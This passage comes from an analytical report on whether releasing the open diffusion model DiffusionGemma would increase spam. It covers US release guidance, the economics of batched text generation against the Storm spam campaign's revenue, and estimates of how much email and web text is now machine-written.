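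If the release did add spam, forums could lower their posting limits and mail providers could tighten their rules, both familiar measures that don't require knowing which model a spammer used. The researchers could help by publishing sample texts early, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Watermarks are less promising, since spammers can remove them. The magazine and the government office would have the hardest task, because limiting submissions or charging for each one would also put off honest contributors.

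### What could change the answer

On these facts, the model probably adds little to the risk of email spam. The researchers can't be as sure about junk web pages or unprotected submission forms. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, which they should state:

- Spammers can't easily close the quality gap. A model that is worse in general might do as well as Gemma 4 at writing loan offers after someone fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples.
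- Other open models remain almost as fast. The speed advantage should be measured again just before release, on hardware that spammers can afford.
- Delivery remains the harder part of the spammer's work. If software agents could open accounts and rent servers cheaply, the text might become a larger share of the cost.
- Nobody quickly builds a much better model from this one. If the researchers publish their method in a paper, however, others might do so even without the weights.

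Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits that better evidence wouldn't remove. It covers only known types of misuse, and it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the harm of withholding a model, so the decision can't rest on it alone. A tiny marginal risk might be too much if hardly anyone had an honest use for the model, while a somewhat larger risk could be acceptable for a model that lets hundreds of laboratories study a new way of generating text.

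### When every release looks small

The main objection to judging releases this way is that each one can look harmless while the total harm keeps growing. Suppose 24 developers release models one after another, and each release increases the volume of spam by 3 per cent. The volume roughly doubles, since 1.03^24 is about 2.03, but even the last developer sees only a 3 per cent increase, because it compares its model with a world that already contains the other 23.

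A spammer needs only one suitable generator, so a new release usually doesn't give spammers anything new, as this calculation assumes it does. If good generators are already free, another that is both slower and worse adds nothing. The total risk grows when a release improves on the best tool available for spam. A series of models, each slightly faster than the last, could increase the risk in this way, so the researchers can't dismiss the objection if their model is the fastest.

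If a team of five withheld its model, that probably wouldn't stop the series, because somebody else would publish a similar one. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody holds back. NTIA warned against a version of this reasoning when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The warning applies less clearly to a model that adds no harm than to one that adds a little.

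Comparing models with a fixed baseline would at least make the accumulation visible. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. The researchers could compare their model both with today's alternatives and with the open models available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. The first comparison estimates what their own decision would change. The second shows how far open models as a group have advanced since that date, which is more useful to mail providers and governments than to one team, because mail providers and governments can respond to the total.

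Better defences could also offset the growth. Filters keep improving while 24 models come out, so the amount of spam that reaches people's inboxes might stay the same or fall. But mail providers and their customers pay for those improvements, so costs can rise even if the amount of spam reaching inboxes doesn't.

The objection is more serious for weapons than for spam. One successful attack with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, whereas spam usually grows gradually and mail providers can react as it does. But they can't reverse the releases. NTIA expected that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the models were public, and by then better defences would be the only remedy.

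### What American guidance covers

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technology or smaller AI models, and the risk from open weights already in circulation. NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights from its assessment, so the researchers' model would have been too small. NTIA concluded in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not restrict the availability of weights at that time. It recommended monitoring the field and keeping the option of restrictions for later models.

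NIST's voluntary guidelines concern deliberate harm to public safety or national security. Their examples include weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. The guidelines apply to models with at least tens of billions of weights, and DiffusionGemma is arguably large enough. The guidelines were not written for ordinary spam, but a developer can still borrow the procedure.

Both documents were based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. NIST had released the second draft of its guidelines five days earlier and invited comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidelines were still a draft in March 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. The institute that wrote them has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards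 for Super Intelligence. Its stated priorities are demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The White House has meanwhile set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it plans to exempt open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review is for closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and cyberattack, though open models could face it later if their capabilities advance sharply. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New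 De Facto AI*, listed the choice of models as an open question. None of these arrangements would require the five researchers to assess the risk of spam, so they would have to do it on their own initiative.

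## What faster sampling does to the cost of a message

DiffusionGemma is several times faster than Gemma 4 when each handles one request at a time. But someone with a million messages to write would generate hundreds of them at once, and Gemma 4 is probably cheaper for that.

### Why a single request wastes the hardware

A graphics processor keeps a model's weights in its memory and must move them to its calculating units for every pass through the network. When an autoregressive model handles one request at a time, the processor moves billions of weights to produce each token. Moving them takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the calculating units mostly sit idle. Engineers call such work memory-bound, as opposed to compute-bound work, which has enough arithmetic to keep the units busy.

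Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, write the speed of a model as a fraction:

tokens per second = calculations per second ÷ calculations per token

A developer can speed up sampling by keeping the processor busier or by doing less arithmetic per token. Diffusion keeps the processor much busier but also does much more arithmetic per token.

### Getting more text from one processor

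The oldest method is batching, or sending many requests through the network together. The processor loads the weights once per pass, no matter how many requests share them. According to Google's documentation, generating a token takes nearly the same time for one user as for 256 users in a batch. Batching doesn't get any single user an answer sooner, but it lets the machine produce far more text in total.

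Drafting, also called speculative decoding, speeds up a single request. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, typically eight, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. According to Google DeepMind, this yields three to six tokens per pass. Lengthening the draft brings diminishing returns because later predictions are more often wrong.

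DiffusionGemma generates about 20 tokens per pass. On every pass it computes probabilities for all 256 positions in a block. The software accepts the tokens with the lowest uncertainty, up to a fixed limit on their combined uncertainty, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It stops when the average uncertainty is very low and the most probable text has stayed the same for two passes in a row. This takes about 12 passes on average, with a limit of 48. Much of the speed came from the last stage of training, which raised the output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20 by making the model's predictions more certain. That might also make its texts more alike, a drawback for a spammer who wants many different wordings, but Google DeepMind's speed tests don't address this.

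Smaller number formats speed up both kinds of model because the processor has less data to move. DiffusionGemma's 25.2 billion weights take up about 50 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 25 at 8 bits and 13 at 4 bits, plus some working space. Google DeepMind says that going from 16 bits to 8 makes a model at most twice as fast, and typically about 1.5 times as fast. A spammer can compress Gemma 4 in the same way, so this gives DiffusionGemma no particular advantage.

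### DiffusionGemma's speed and quality

The table compares DiffusionGemma with the version of Gemma 4 that has the same number of weights. The speeds are for one request on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor, and come from Google's launch chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. The scores come from the model card on Hugging Face, where Google published the weights.

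| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request | 303 | 1,107 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| The same kind of questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3% | 73.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3% | 69.1% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BigBench Extra Hard) | 64.8% | 47.6% |
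| Very hard expert questions (HLE, without tools) | 8.7% | 11.0% |

DiffusionGemma is 3.7 times as fast as Gemma 4, whose 303 tokens per second already includes the speedup from drafting. Google DeepMind's August report puts DiffusionGemma's speed at roughly 1,500 tokens per second, which is higher than the figure in the launch chart.

DiffusionGemma scores about five points lower than Gemma 4 on the knowledge tests and 17 to 19 points lower on mathematics and puzzles. It does better only on the expert questions, where both models get most answers wrong. The loss of quality may hardly matter for spam, because none of these tests measures whether an advertisement is persuasive, and writing a message to sell sunglasses doesn't require competition mathematics.

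The speed advantage may be smaller for spam too. The launch chart that compares speed with quality uses science questions and programming problems, and Google DeepMind found that the model needs fewer passes for structured text such as code than for ordinary prose. Short messages also leave part of the block unused. For a 200-token email, the model still processes all 256 positions, so more than a fifth of the computation produces no useful text.

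### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one user waits for an answer, and throughput is how much text the machine produces per hour. Generating many messages at once can raise throughput even though each message takes longer. Someone editing a document cares about latency, but a spammer with a million emails to prepare by tomorrow cares only about throughput and has enough emails to generate them in large batches.

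O'Donoghue and Flennerhag acknowledged the difference when they announced DiffusionGemma. They wrote that on busy cloud servers its parallel method offers "diminishing returns and can result in higher serving costs", because autoregressive models can already keep such servers fully occupied. They added that its throughput advantage is strongest for small and medium batches on a single processor.

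DiffusionGemma needs about 12 passes to clean up a block and one more to add the finished block to the text so far. Each position therefore goes through the network about 13 times, whereas each new token in an autoregressive model goes through once. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time when the chip has idle computing capacity. Once a large batch uses up that capacity, every extra pass takes time that could go to another message.

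Peng and colleagues measured the same reversal with older models. They ran an 8-billion-weight autoregressive model and a 7-billion-weight block diffusion model on the same processor, generating 256 tokens per request in batches of 1 to 64. With a technique for accepting several tokens per pass, the diffusion model was faster for single requests. It kept its lead up to batches of about four with short prompts, but only up to about two with 920-token prompts. They used a general research library rather than software built for busy servers, and DiffusionGemma produces more tokens per pass, so the exact turning points are a poor guide to DiffusionGemma's. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, also found that autoregressive models had higher throughput in batches.

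NVIDIA, which optimised DiffusionGemma for its processors, advertises that the model's speed lowers serving costs and allows more simultaneous users. That can be true of a lightly loaded machine, but it conflicts with Google's warning about busy ones. NVIDIA also has its own diffusion models, and Kuleshov and colleagues cite its report of two to eight times the throughput of comparable autoregressive models at similar quality. That figure is hard to apply to spam without knowing the batch size.

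Better software could narrow the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models in large batches. *BlockServe* (2026) reports that its system for batching requests to diffusion models raised one model's throughput on a programming test from 231.5 to 552.6 tokens per second. The baseline was another way of running the same model, so the result doesn't show that diffusion has caught up. For now, the settings recommended in vLLM's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, a guide to running that model on widely used free server software, allow only four requests at a time because more can exhaust the memory.

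DiffusionGemma can also generate text one token at a time, which scores higher than its diffusion mode but lower than Gemma 4. A spammer could use the token-by-token mode for large batches, but would do better to download Gemma 4.

### The profit on a message

Whether any of this matters to a spammer depends on the profit per message:

profit = (response rate × revenue per response) − generation cost − delivery cost − account cost

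The response rate is the share of messages sent that lead to a sale or other payment. Delivery covers servers, addresses and hijacked machines. Accounts are the email, forum or social media accounts that a spammer has to open or buy and loses when a provider closes them.

Suppose a spammer rents an H100 for $2.50 an hour and wants a million different messages of 200 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. At 303 tokens per second, Gemma 4 takes about 183 hours and costs $458. At 1,107 tokens per second, DiffusionGemma takes about 50 hours and costs $125. DiffusionGemma therefore saves the spammer $333, or about a thirtieth of a cent per message.

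But this spammer is using the machine inefficiently, because it could write many messages at once. DiffusionGemma's speed gives a rough estimate of the cost of working in batches. Each of its passes processes 256 positions and yields about 20 finished tokens. If Gemma 4 writes 256 messages together, each pass also processes 256 positions through a network of the same size, so it should take about as long, but it yields 256 finished tokens, almost 13 times as many. At that rate, around 14,000 tokens per second, the million messages would take about four hours and cost about $10.

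A real server would fall somewhat short of this, since it also has to keep track of 256 separate texts. Still, market prices suggest the estimate is about right. In October 2024, the cheapest model in a price table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cost $0.07 per million tokens, so 200 million tokens would have cost $14. The actual bill would have been higher, because the table averages the prices for reading and writing text, and writing usually costs more.

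| How the spammer generates a million different messages | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, one at a time | $458 |
| DiffusionGemma, one at a time | $125 |
| Gemma 4, 256 at a time (estimate) | about $10 |
| DiffusionGemma, in equally large batches | probably more than Gemma 4 |

Batching requests to an ordinary model lowers the cost of a message far more than switching to a diffusion model does. Spammers could already do this before DiffusionGemma existed, because the software is free and the technique is standard.

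A spammer might prefer to use a home computer. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag give a speed of more than 700 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, an expensive gaming graphics card. At that rate, a million messages take a little over three days. If the computer draws 0.7 kilowatts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, they cost about $11 to generate, not counting the card. Gemma 4 can also work in batches on such a card, if memory allows, so the home spammer doesn't need diffusion either. Diffusion's speed advantage may be smaller on computers whose processor and graphics unit share memory, such as Apple's.

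Answering a single request faster would probably help little, even in live conversation, such as when a romance scammer's software chats with a victim. Gemma 4 already writes a 200-token reply in about two-thirds of a second, and DiffusionGemma takes less than a fifth of a second. A victim would hardly notice the difference, and the software might even have to add a delay to seem human.

### What one campaign earned

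The income side of the formula is harder to estimate because spammers don't publish accounts. The best measurement is from 2008, when computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Some of the network's instructions passed through machines the researchers controlled, so they could change the links in the outgoing messages to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy showed an error at the checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

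| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by the recipients' mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Value of those purchases | $2,731.88 |

The pharmacy spam that the researchers tracked produced one sale per 12.4 million messages and $7.86 in revenue per million. All but one of the sales were for "male enhancement" products. The researchers handled only about 1.5 per cent of the network and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. They cautioned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

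Writing a different text for each of Storm's messages would have cost $159,000 with Gemma 4 answering one request at a time and $44,000 with DiffusionGemma. At the batch rate of about $10 per million messages, it would have cost about $3,400, still more than the sales were worth. The pharmacy's owners probably kept about half of the revenue, which would leave the spammer with less than $4 per million messages.

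Delivery was an even bigger problem. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time, so this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send. At that price, the campaign would not have been profitable even if the text had been free. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already hijacked, so that sending another million messages cost them very little.

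### Reusing a text

Like most bulk mailers, Storm's operators used templates rather than writing 347 million different messages. Sending the same text to *n* people divides the generation cost per message by *n*.

| Generation cost per million messages sent | A new text for each person | Each text sent to 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, one at a time | $458 | 46 cents |
| DiffusionGemma, one at a time | $125 | 13 cents |
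| Gemma 4, 256 at a time (estimate) | about $10 | about 1 cent |

If each text goes to a thousand people, the faster model saves 33 cents per million messages. Delivering a million messages was priced at $80 in 2008, so the saving is too small to change a spammer's plans. It shrinks further if the model writes a template with interchangeable phrases, since one request can then supply tens of thousands of versions.

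Generating a new text for each person is worthwhile only if it brings in more than it costs. It might get more messages past filters that look for repeated wording, or persuade more readers. If it had doubled Storm's revenue from $7.86 to $15.72 per million messages, the extra $7.86 would not quite have covered the $10 cost of generation. Sending each text to ten people would have cut that cost to $1 and might have kept most of the benefit. New wording couldn't have helped with messages that mail servers refused because the address didn't exist or the sending computer was on a blocklist.

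### When the speed decides

Faster sampling turns a loss into a profit only when the money left for text falls between the faster model's generation cost and the slower model's. A campaign that brings in $300 per million messages and spends $100 on delivery and accounts has $200 left for text. If every message needs its own text and the spammer generates the texts one at a time, the campaign loses $258 with Gemma 4 and makes $75 with DiffusionGemma. This case should worry a developer because the faster model makes it profitable to send a million messages that nobody would have sent before.

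The same campaign makes about $190 if the spammer runs Gemma 4 in batches. DiffusionGemma therefore makes the difference between profit and loss only for a spammer who needs a new text for every recipient and can't generate the texts in batches. A fraud that earns $10,000 per million messages is profitable at any of these speeds, because generation would take 4.6 per cent of the revenue at the slowest and about 0.1 per cent in batches.

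Releasing a model several times cheaper to run than Gemma 4 in large batches, at similar quality, could matter more, because it could bring the cost of unique text below even Storm's low revenue. At $2.50 an hour, that would take about 18,000 tokens per second on one processor, or about 35,000 if the spammer kept only half of the sales. These speeds aren't far above the estimate for Gemma 4. A developer assessing the spam risk of a fast model should therefore measure its throughput in the largest batches the hardware can hold. The single-user speed in a launch announcement is a poor guide to that throughput.

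### A page that carries advertising

Junk web pages have different economics, because each page needs its own text but can earn money from many visitors. Suppose a page is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words, and its advertisements pay $5 per thousand views, or half a cent per view. Advertising rates vary widely by subject and country.

At $2.50 an hour, Gemma 4 writes the page for 0.23 cents and DiffusionGemma for 0.06 cents when each works on one page at a time. In batches, Gemma 4 writes it for about 0.005 cents. To cover these costs, a site would need 46 views per hundred pages with Gemma 4 working one page at a time, 13 with DiffusionGemma and one with Gemma 4 in batches. Any page with a handful of readers earns many times its generation cost, whichever model wrote it.

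Faster sampling matters here only for pages that almost nobody visits. A spammer might publish a million of them in the hope that a few rank well in search results, and cheaper text makes this more attractive. But the spammer also has to pay for domains and hosting, and loses the income when a search engine removes the site. With batching, the text for a million pages costs about $50, so these other costs probably determine how many pages are profitable to publish.

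### How fast the price is falling anyway

The price of machine-written text was falling quickly before DiffusionGemma came out. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks, and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were in the last year of the data, which run to early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

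The lower end of its table is closer to what a spammer needs. In November 2021 GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, and by October 2024 a better model cost 7 cents, a decline of roughly tenfold a year. A million 200-token messages would have cost $12,000 in 2021 and $14 in 2024. That drop is much larger than the difference between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline for the strongest models, with prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They used prices from April 2024 onwards and calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. This includes the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer, which a price per token leaves out. They also tried to separate the causes of the decline. To filter out cuts in profit margins, they used open models, whose prices should stay close to the cost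 of running them because anyone can offer them for rent. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30 per cent a year.

| How many times cheaper per year | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last row gives estimated algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, which includes better training and smaller models as well as faster sampling. In mathematics, the difference between the first two rows suggests that competition more than doubled the rate of decline. The figures are rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the 3.2, and they cover only models that were the best value when they appeared.

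Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 1.7-fold a year for the least capable models, compared with 31-fold for the most capable group. Spam needs only modest ability, so the slower rate is probably more relevant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) used a different method and found a similar rate for models costing less than $0.50 per million tokens. Their price halves every 1.1 years, a 1.9-fold fall each year. Du's fit is weak because prices vary a great deal between companies, and the calculation doesn't hold quality constant.

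Unlike Gundlach's group, Du attributes almost all of the price decline to software and model design, and almost none to cheaper processors. Du also found that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war, so some of the decline attributed to software may have come from thinner profit margins.

If DiffusionGemma's 3.7-fold speed advantage did carry over to bulk writing, it would equal about 14 months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or about two and a half years of the slower decline for weak models. Withholding such a model would delay the cheaper text by at most about that long.

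## How much email and web text is machine-written

Machine-written text was cheap well before DiffusionGemma came out, and people have sent and published a lot of it. Language models wrote at least half of the April 2025 spam in one large collection of malicious email. On the web, estimates for 2026 range from 10 per cent of English pages to half of new English articles. These estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things, and none of them set out to count spam.

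### Spam and fraud in email

The best evidence on email comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). It covers hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

The researchers could not tell directly which emails came from a language model, but they assumed that people had written practically all email sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Under that assumption, any earlier email that a detector flags must be a false alarm, so the share it flags is its false-alarm rate on real spam. If a detector flags 1 in 100 emails from the summer of 2022 and 52 in 100 from April 2025, false alarms at the 2022 rate would explain less than one of those 52.

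The researchers also generated malicious emails with language models to test the detectors. All three detection methods, run on the whole collection, showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release. By the most precise method, models had written at least about 51 per cent of the spam and about 14 per cent of the business email compromise by April 2025. In that kind of fraud, the sender typically asks a senior person in a company, such as the finance director, to transfer money. A fraudster who writes only a few such messages probably has less reason to automate the writing than a spammer who sends millions.

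Spammers seem to have used the models mostly to tidy up their English. The researchers' summary for Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), describes the machine-written emails as more formal and sophisticated than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors. Both kinds pressed the reader to act urgently about as much. In Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), Hao said that attackers were improving the quality of their emails without changing their strategies.

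Some emails also looked like reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends several versions of an advertisement to see which gets the most responses. The researchers didn't have the spammers' records, so they can't tell whether anyone compared the results. The spammers may have only wanted to get past filters that look for repeated text. Either way, generating a thousand variants takes so little computing that nobody needs fast sampling to do it.

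The 51 per cent figure applies to mail that Barracuda detected, most of it sent to people in English-speaking countries. If polished emails get past filters more often, the machine-written share of all spam could be higher. The data stop in April 2025, before DiffusionGemma existed, so spammers were already using language models widely without it. Because a detector works only from the text, it can't identify which model wrote an email or whether the spammer downloaded that model or paid for a service.

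### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector misses some machine-written text and wrongly flags some human text. These mistakes rarely cancel out, so the share of pages it flags can be far from the true share.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram. It wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022 and caught 72 per cent of the machine-written texts in a standard test collection. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 web pages contained AI text, the detector would catch 144 of them and wrongly flag 36 of the other 800.

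| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With AI text | 200 | 144 (72%) |
| Without AI text | 800 | 36 (4.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The detector flags 18 per cent of the pages, although the true share is 20 per cent. A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (18 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or 13.5 ÷ 67.5, which is 20 per cent.

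The uncorrected share is much less accurate when AI text is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages contain any, the detector flags about 7 of them and 45 human pages, giving an uncorrected share of about 5 per cent when the true share is 1 per cent. With these error rates, the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below about 14 per cent and too low when it is above that. Uncorrected shares tracked over time therefore make the growth of AI text look slower than it was.

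The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the detector caught 60 per cent of AI text instead of 72, the 18 per cent of pages it flagged would imply a true share of 24 per cent. If it caught 90 per cent, the true share would be 16 per cent. Researchers can measure false alarms on old web pages, but they must estimate the detection rate from test collections, which may not resemble what people publish today. Visokay and colleagues left out test texts similar to those Open Pangram had trained on. Including them would have raised its apparent detection rate to about 90 per cent and made the estimate of AI text on the web roughly a fifth too low.

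The error rates also vary with the kind of page. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of old pages that combined English with another language, apparently because of features of the site's template. Visokay and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model whose false-alarm rate varied with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page with English text. To check their assumption that people had written the old pages, they ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two.

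### Web pages in August 2026

With this correction, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their sample has 5.1 million pages in all languages, drawn from 71 snapshots taken since January 2019 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large part of the public web roughly once a month. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

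The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The share also varies a lot by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most-linked sites | 11.6% |
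| On the least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The last two rows group sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. Visokay and colleagues divided the web into six tiers by this score, and the two lowest account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021. But those tiers hold 70.5 per cent of the pages, so they would account for most of the growth even if the machine-written share rose equally in every tier. A fairer comparison, which holds the mix of pages constant, shows that the share rose by 24 percentage points in the two lowest tiers and 16 in the others.

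Having few links is not a sign that a site is spam. The lowest tiers contain 99 per cent of domains, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. New sites would probably start in these tiers whether or not they were spam.

The statistical interval around the 23.6 per cent is narrow, from 22.9 to 24.4, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong. A rise in flagged pages since 2022 could mean more AI text or more false alarms, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after the end of 2021, and then stayed the same. In a small pilot, they let the false-alarm rate drift between snapshots and estimated the latest share at anywhere between 9 and 22 per cent, with AI text declining towards the end. The acceleration since early 2025 is therefore less certain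 than the overall rise since 2022.

The low figure for pages without English is also uncertain because Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of the machine-written texts in a test collection covering several other languages. The figure therefore depends much more on the correction.

### Whole sites of generated text

A publisher can now create an entire website from a short description. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites where a language model had written most or all of the informational text. Its software takes 15 pages from a site and removes menus and other repeated material. Each page must have at least 200 tokens of English prose. The detector Binoculars scores each page by how predictable the text is to a language model, and a small classifier then labels the site from the spread of the scores.

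The software missed 15.2 per cent of generated sites when it examined one page from each, but only 1.5 per cent when it examined 15. It wrongly labelled 0.12 per cent of sites from 2014 as generated. Of 328 sites with human text that a model had only polished, it labelled at most three as generated in any trial.

He and Govindan applied the method to 117,069 sites that Common Crawl had archived between 2020 and July 2026, and classified 7.3 per cent of them as mostly machine-written. At the measured error rate, about 130 of those 8,526 sites would be false alarms. New sites were more likely to be generated:

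| Sites first archived in | Mostly machine-written |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 2.0% |
| First half of 2025 | 25.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 20.9% |

The archive date only approximates a site's age, and the 2026 figure rests on 2,839 sites. The drop since early 2025 may come from the detector. He and Govindan made test sites with models released in 2026, and their software missed every one written by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. It also missed all 67 sites they created in September 2026 with a tool from the website company Wix, although it had caught nearly all of those they made with it in 2025. The 20.9 per cent is therefore a minimum. Pangram's commercial detector recognised the new sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

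#### Search results

Many of these sites reach readers through search. In 2025 He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Microsoft's search engine Bing and were able to classify 18,169 of the sites it returned. Of these, 13.6 per cent were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 per cent of the questions. Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites, at a median of 12 versus 11 for the others.

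Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had an archived page from before 2023. Some were old addresses reused for new content, such as CGS.org, which once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Others had switched from human to generated text and seem to have started publishing faster. Among sites with a steady record of earlier pages, the typical machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times as many for the typical site that wasn't machine-written. These numbers depend partly on how often the Internet Archive visited each site.

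#### Signs of a commercial motive

In the Common Crawl sample, about 80 per cent of the machine-written sites had a clear financial purpose, such as selling something or carrying advertisements, compared with 60 per cent of the other sites. In Bing's results the two groups were about equally commercial, so a financial purpose doesn't by itself distinguish generated sites from human ones.

Only 3.1 per cent of the machine-written sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6 per cent of the others. This suggests that the machine-written sites rely more on one-time visitors from search. They were also about twice as likely to share an account on Google's advertising service, AdSense, with another site.

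The largest group that He and Govindan found has 18 sites that share one AdSense account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites have more than 290,000 articles. By the estimates in the previous section, if each article is 1,000 tokens long, Gemma 4 could write them all for about $665 one at a time or $15 in batches, and using DiffusionGemma instead would save the owner less than $500.

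Another group has 32 nearly identical sites without advertisements. They link to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to site owners who want a higher search ranking. These sites are plainly search spam, but a count of pages with advertisements would exclude them.

### New articles and old pages

The highest estimate for the web comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and covers only newly published articles. Graphite, a marketing agency that works on search traffic, sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. AI wrote most of the text in 36 per cent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 48 per cent after two years. The share then stayed close to half for five quarters and was 49.9 per cent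 in early 2026.

Graphite measured its detectors' errors but did not correct the result for them. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of a figure near 50 per cent. They missed, on average, less than 2 per cent of the unedited articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

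Graphite suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that generated articles did badly in search. It reports that these articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Bing's results in 2025 don't fit this explanation well, though Google may treat the same sites differently.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure. They used Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found signs of AI writing on 10 per cent of pages in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a date in their code, according to the study's methodology, so the 35 per cent figure describes a small group that may differ from the rest.

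Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detector error, but they also found changes in style without relying on a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y", which is typical of language models, had nearly tripled but was still rare. Some of the increase could come from people who have picked up the style.

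### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it counted | What qualified as AI text | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam caught by Barracuda, April 2025 | Generated emails | At least 51% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 23.6% |
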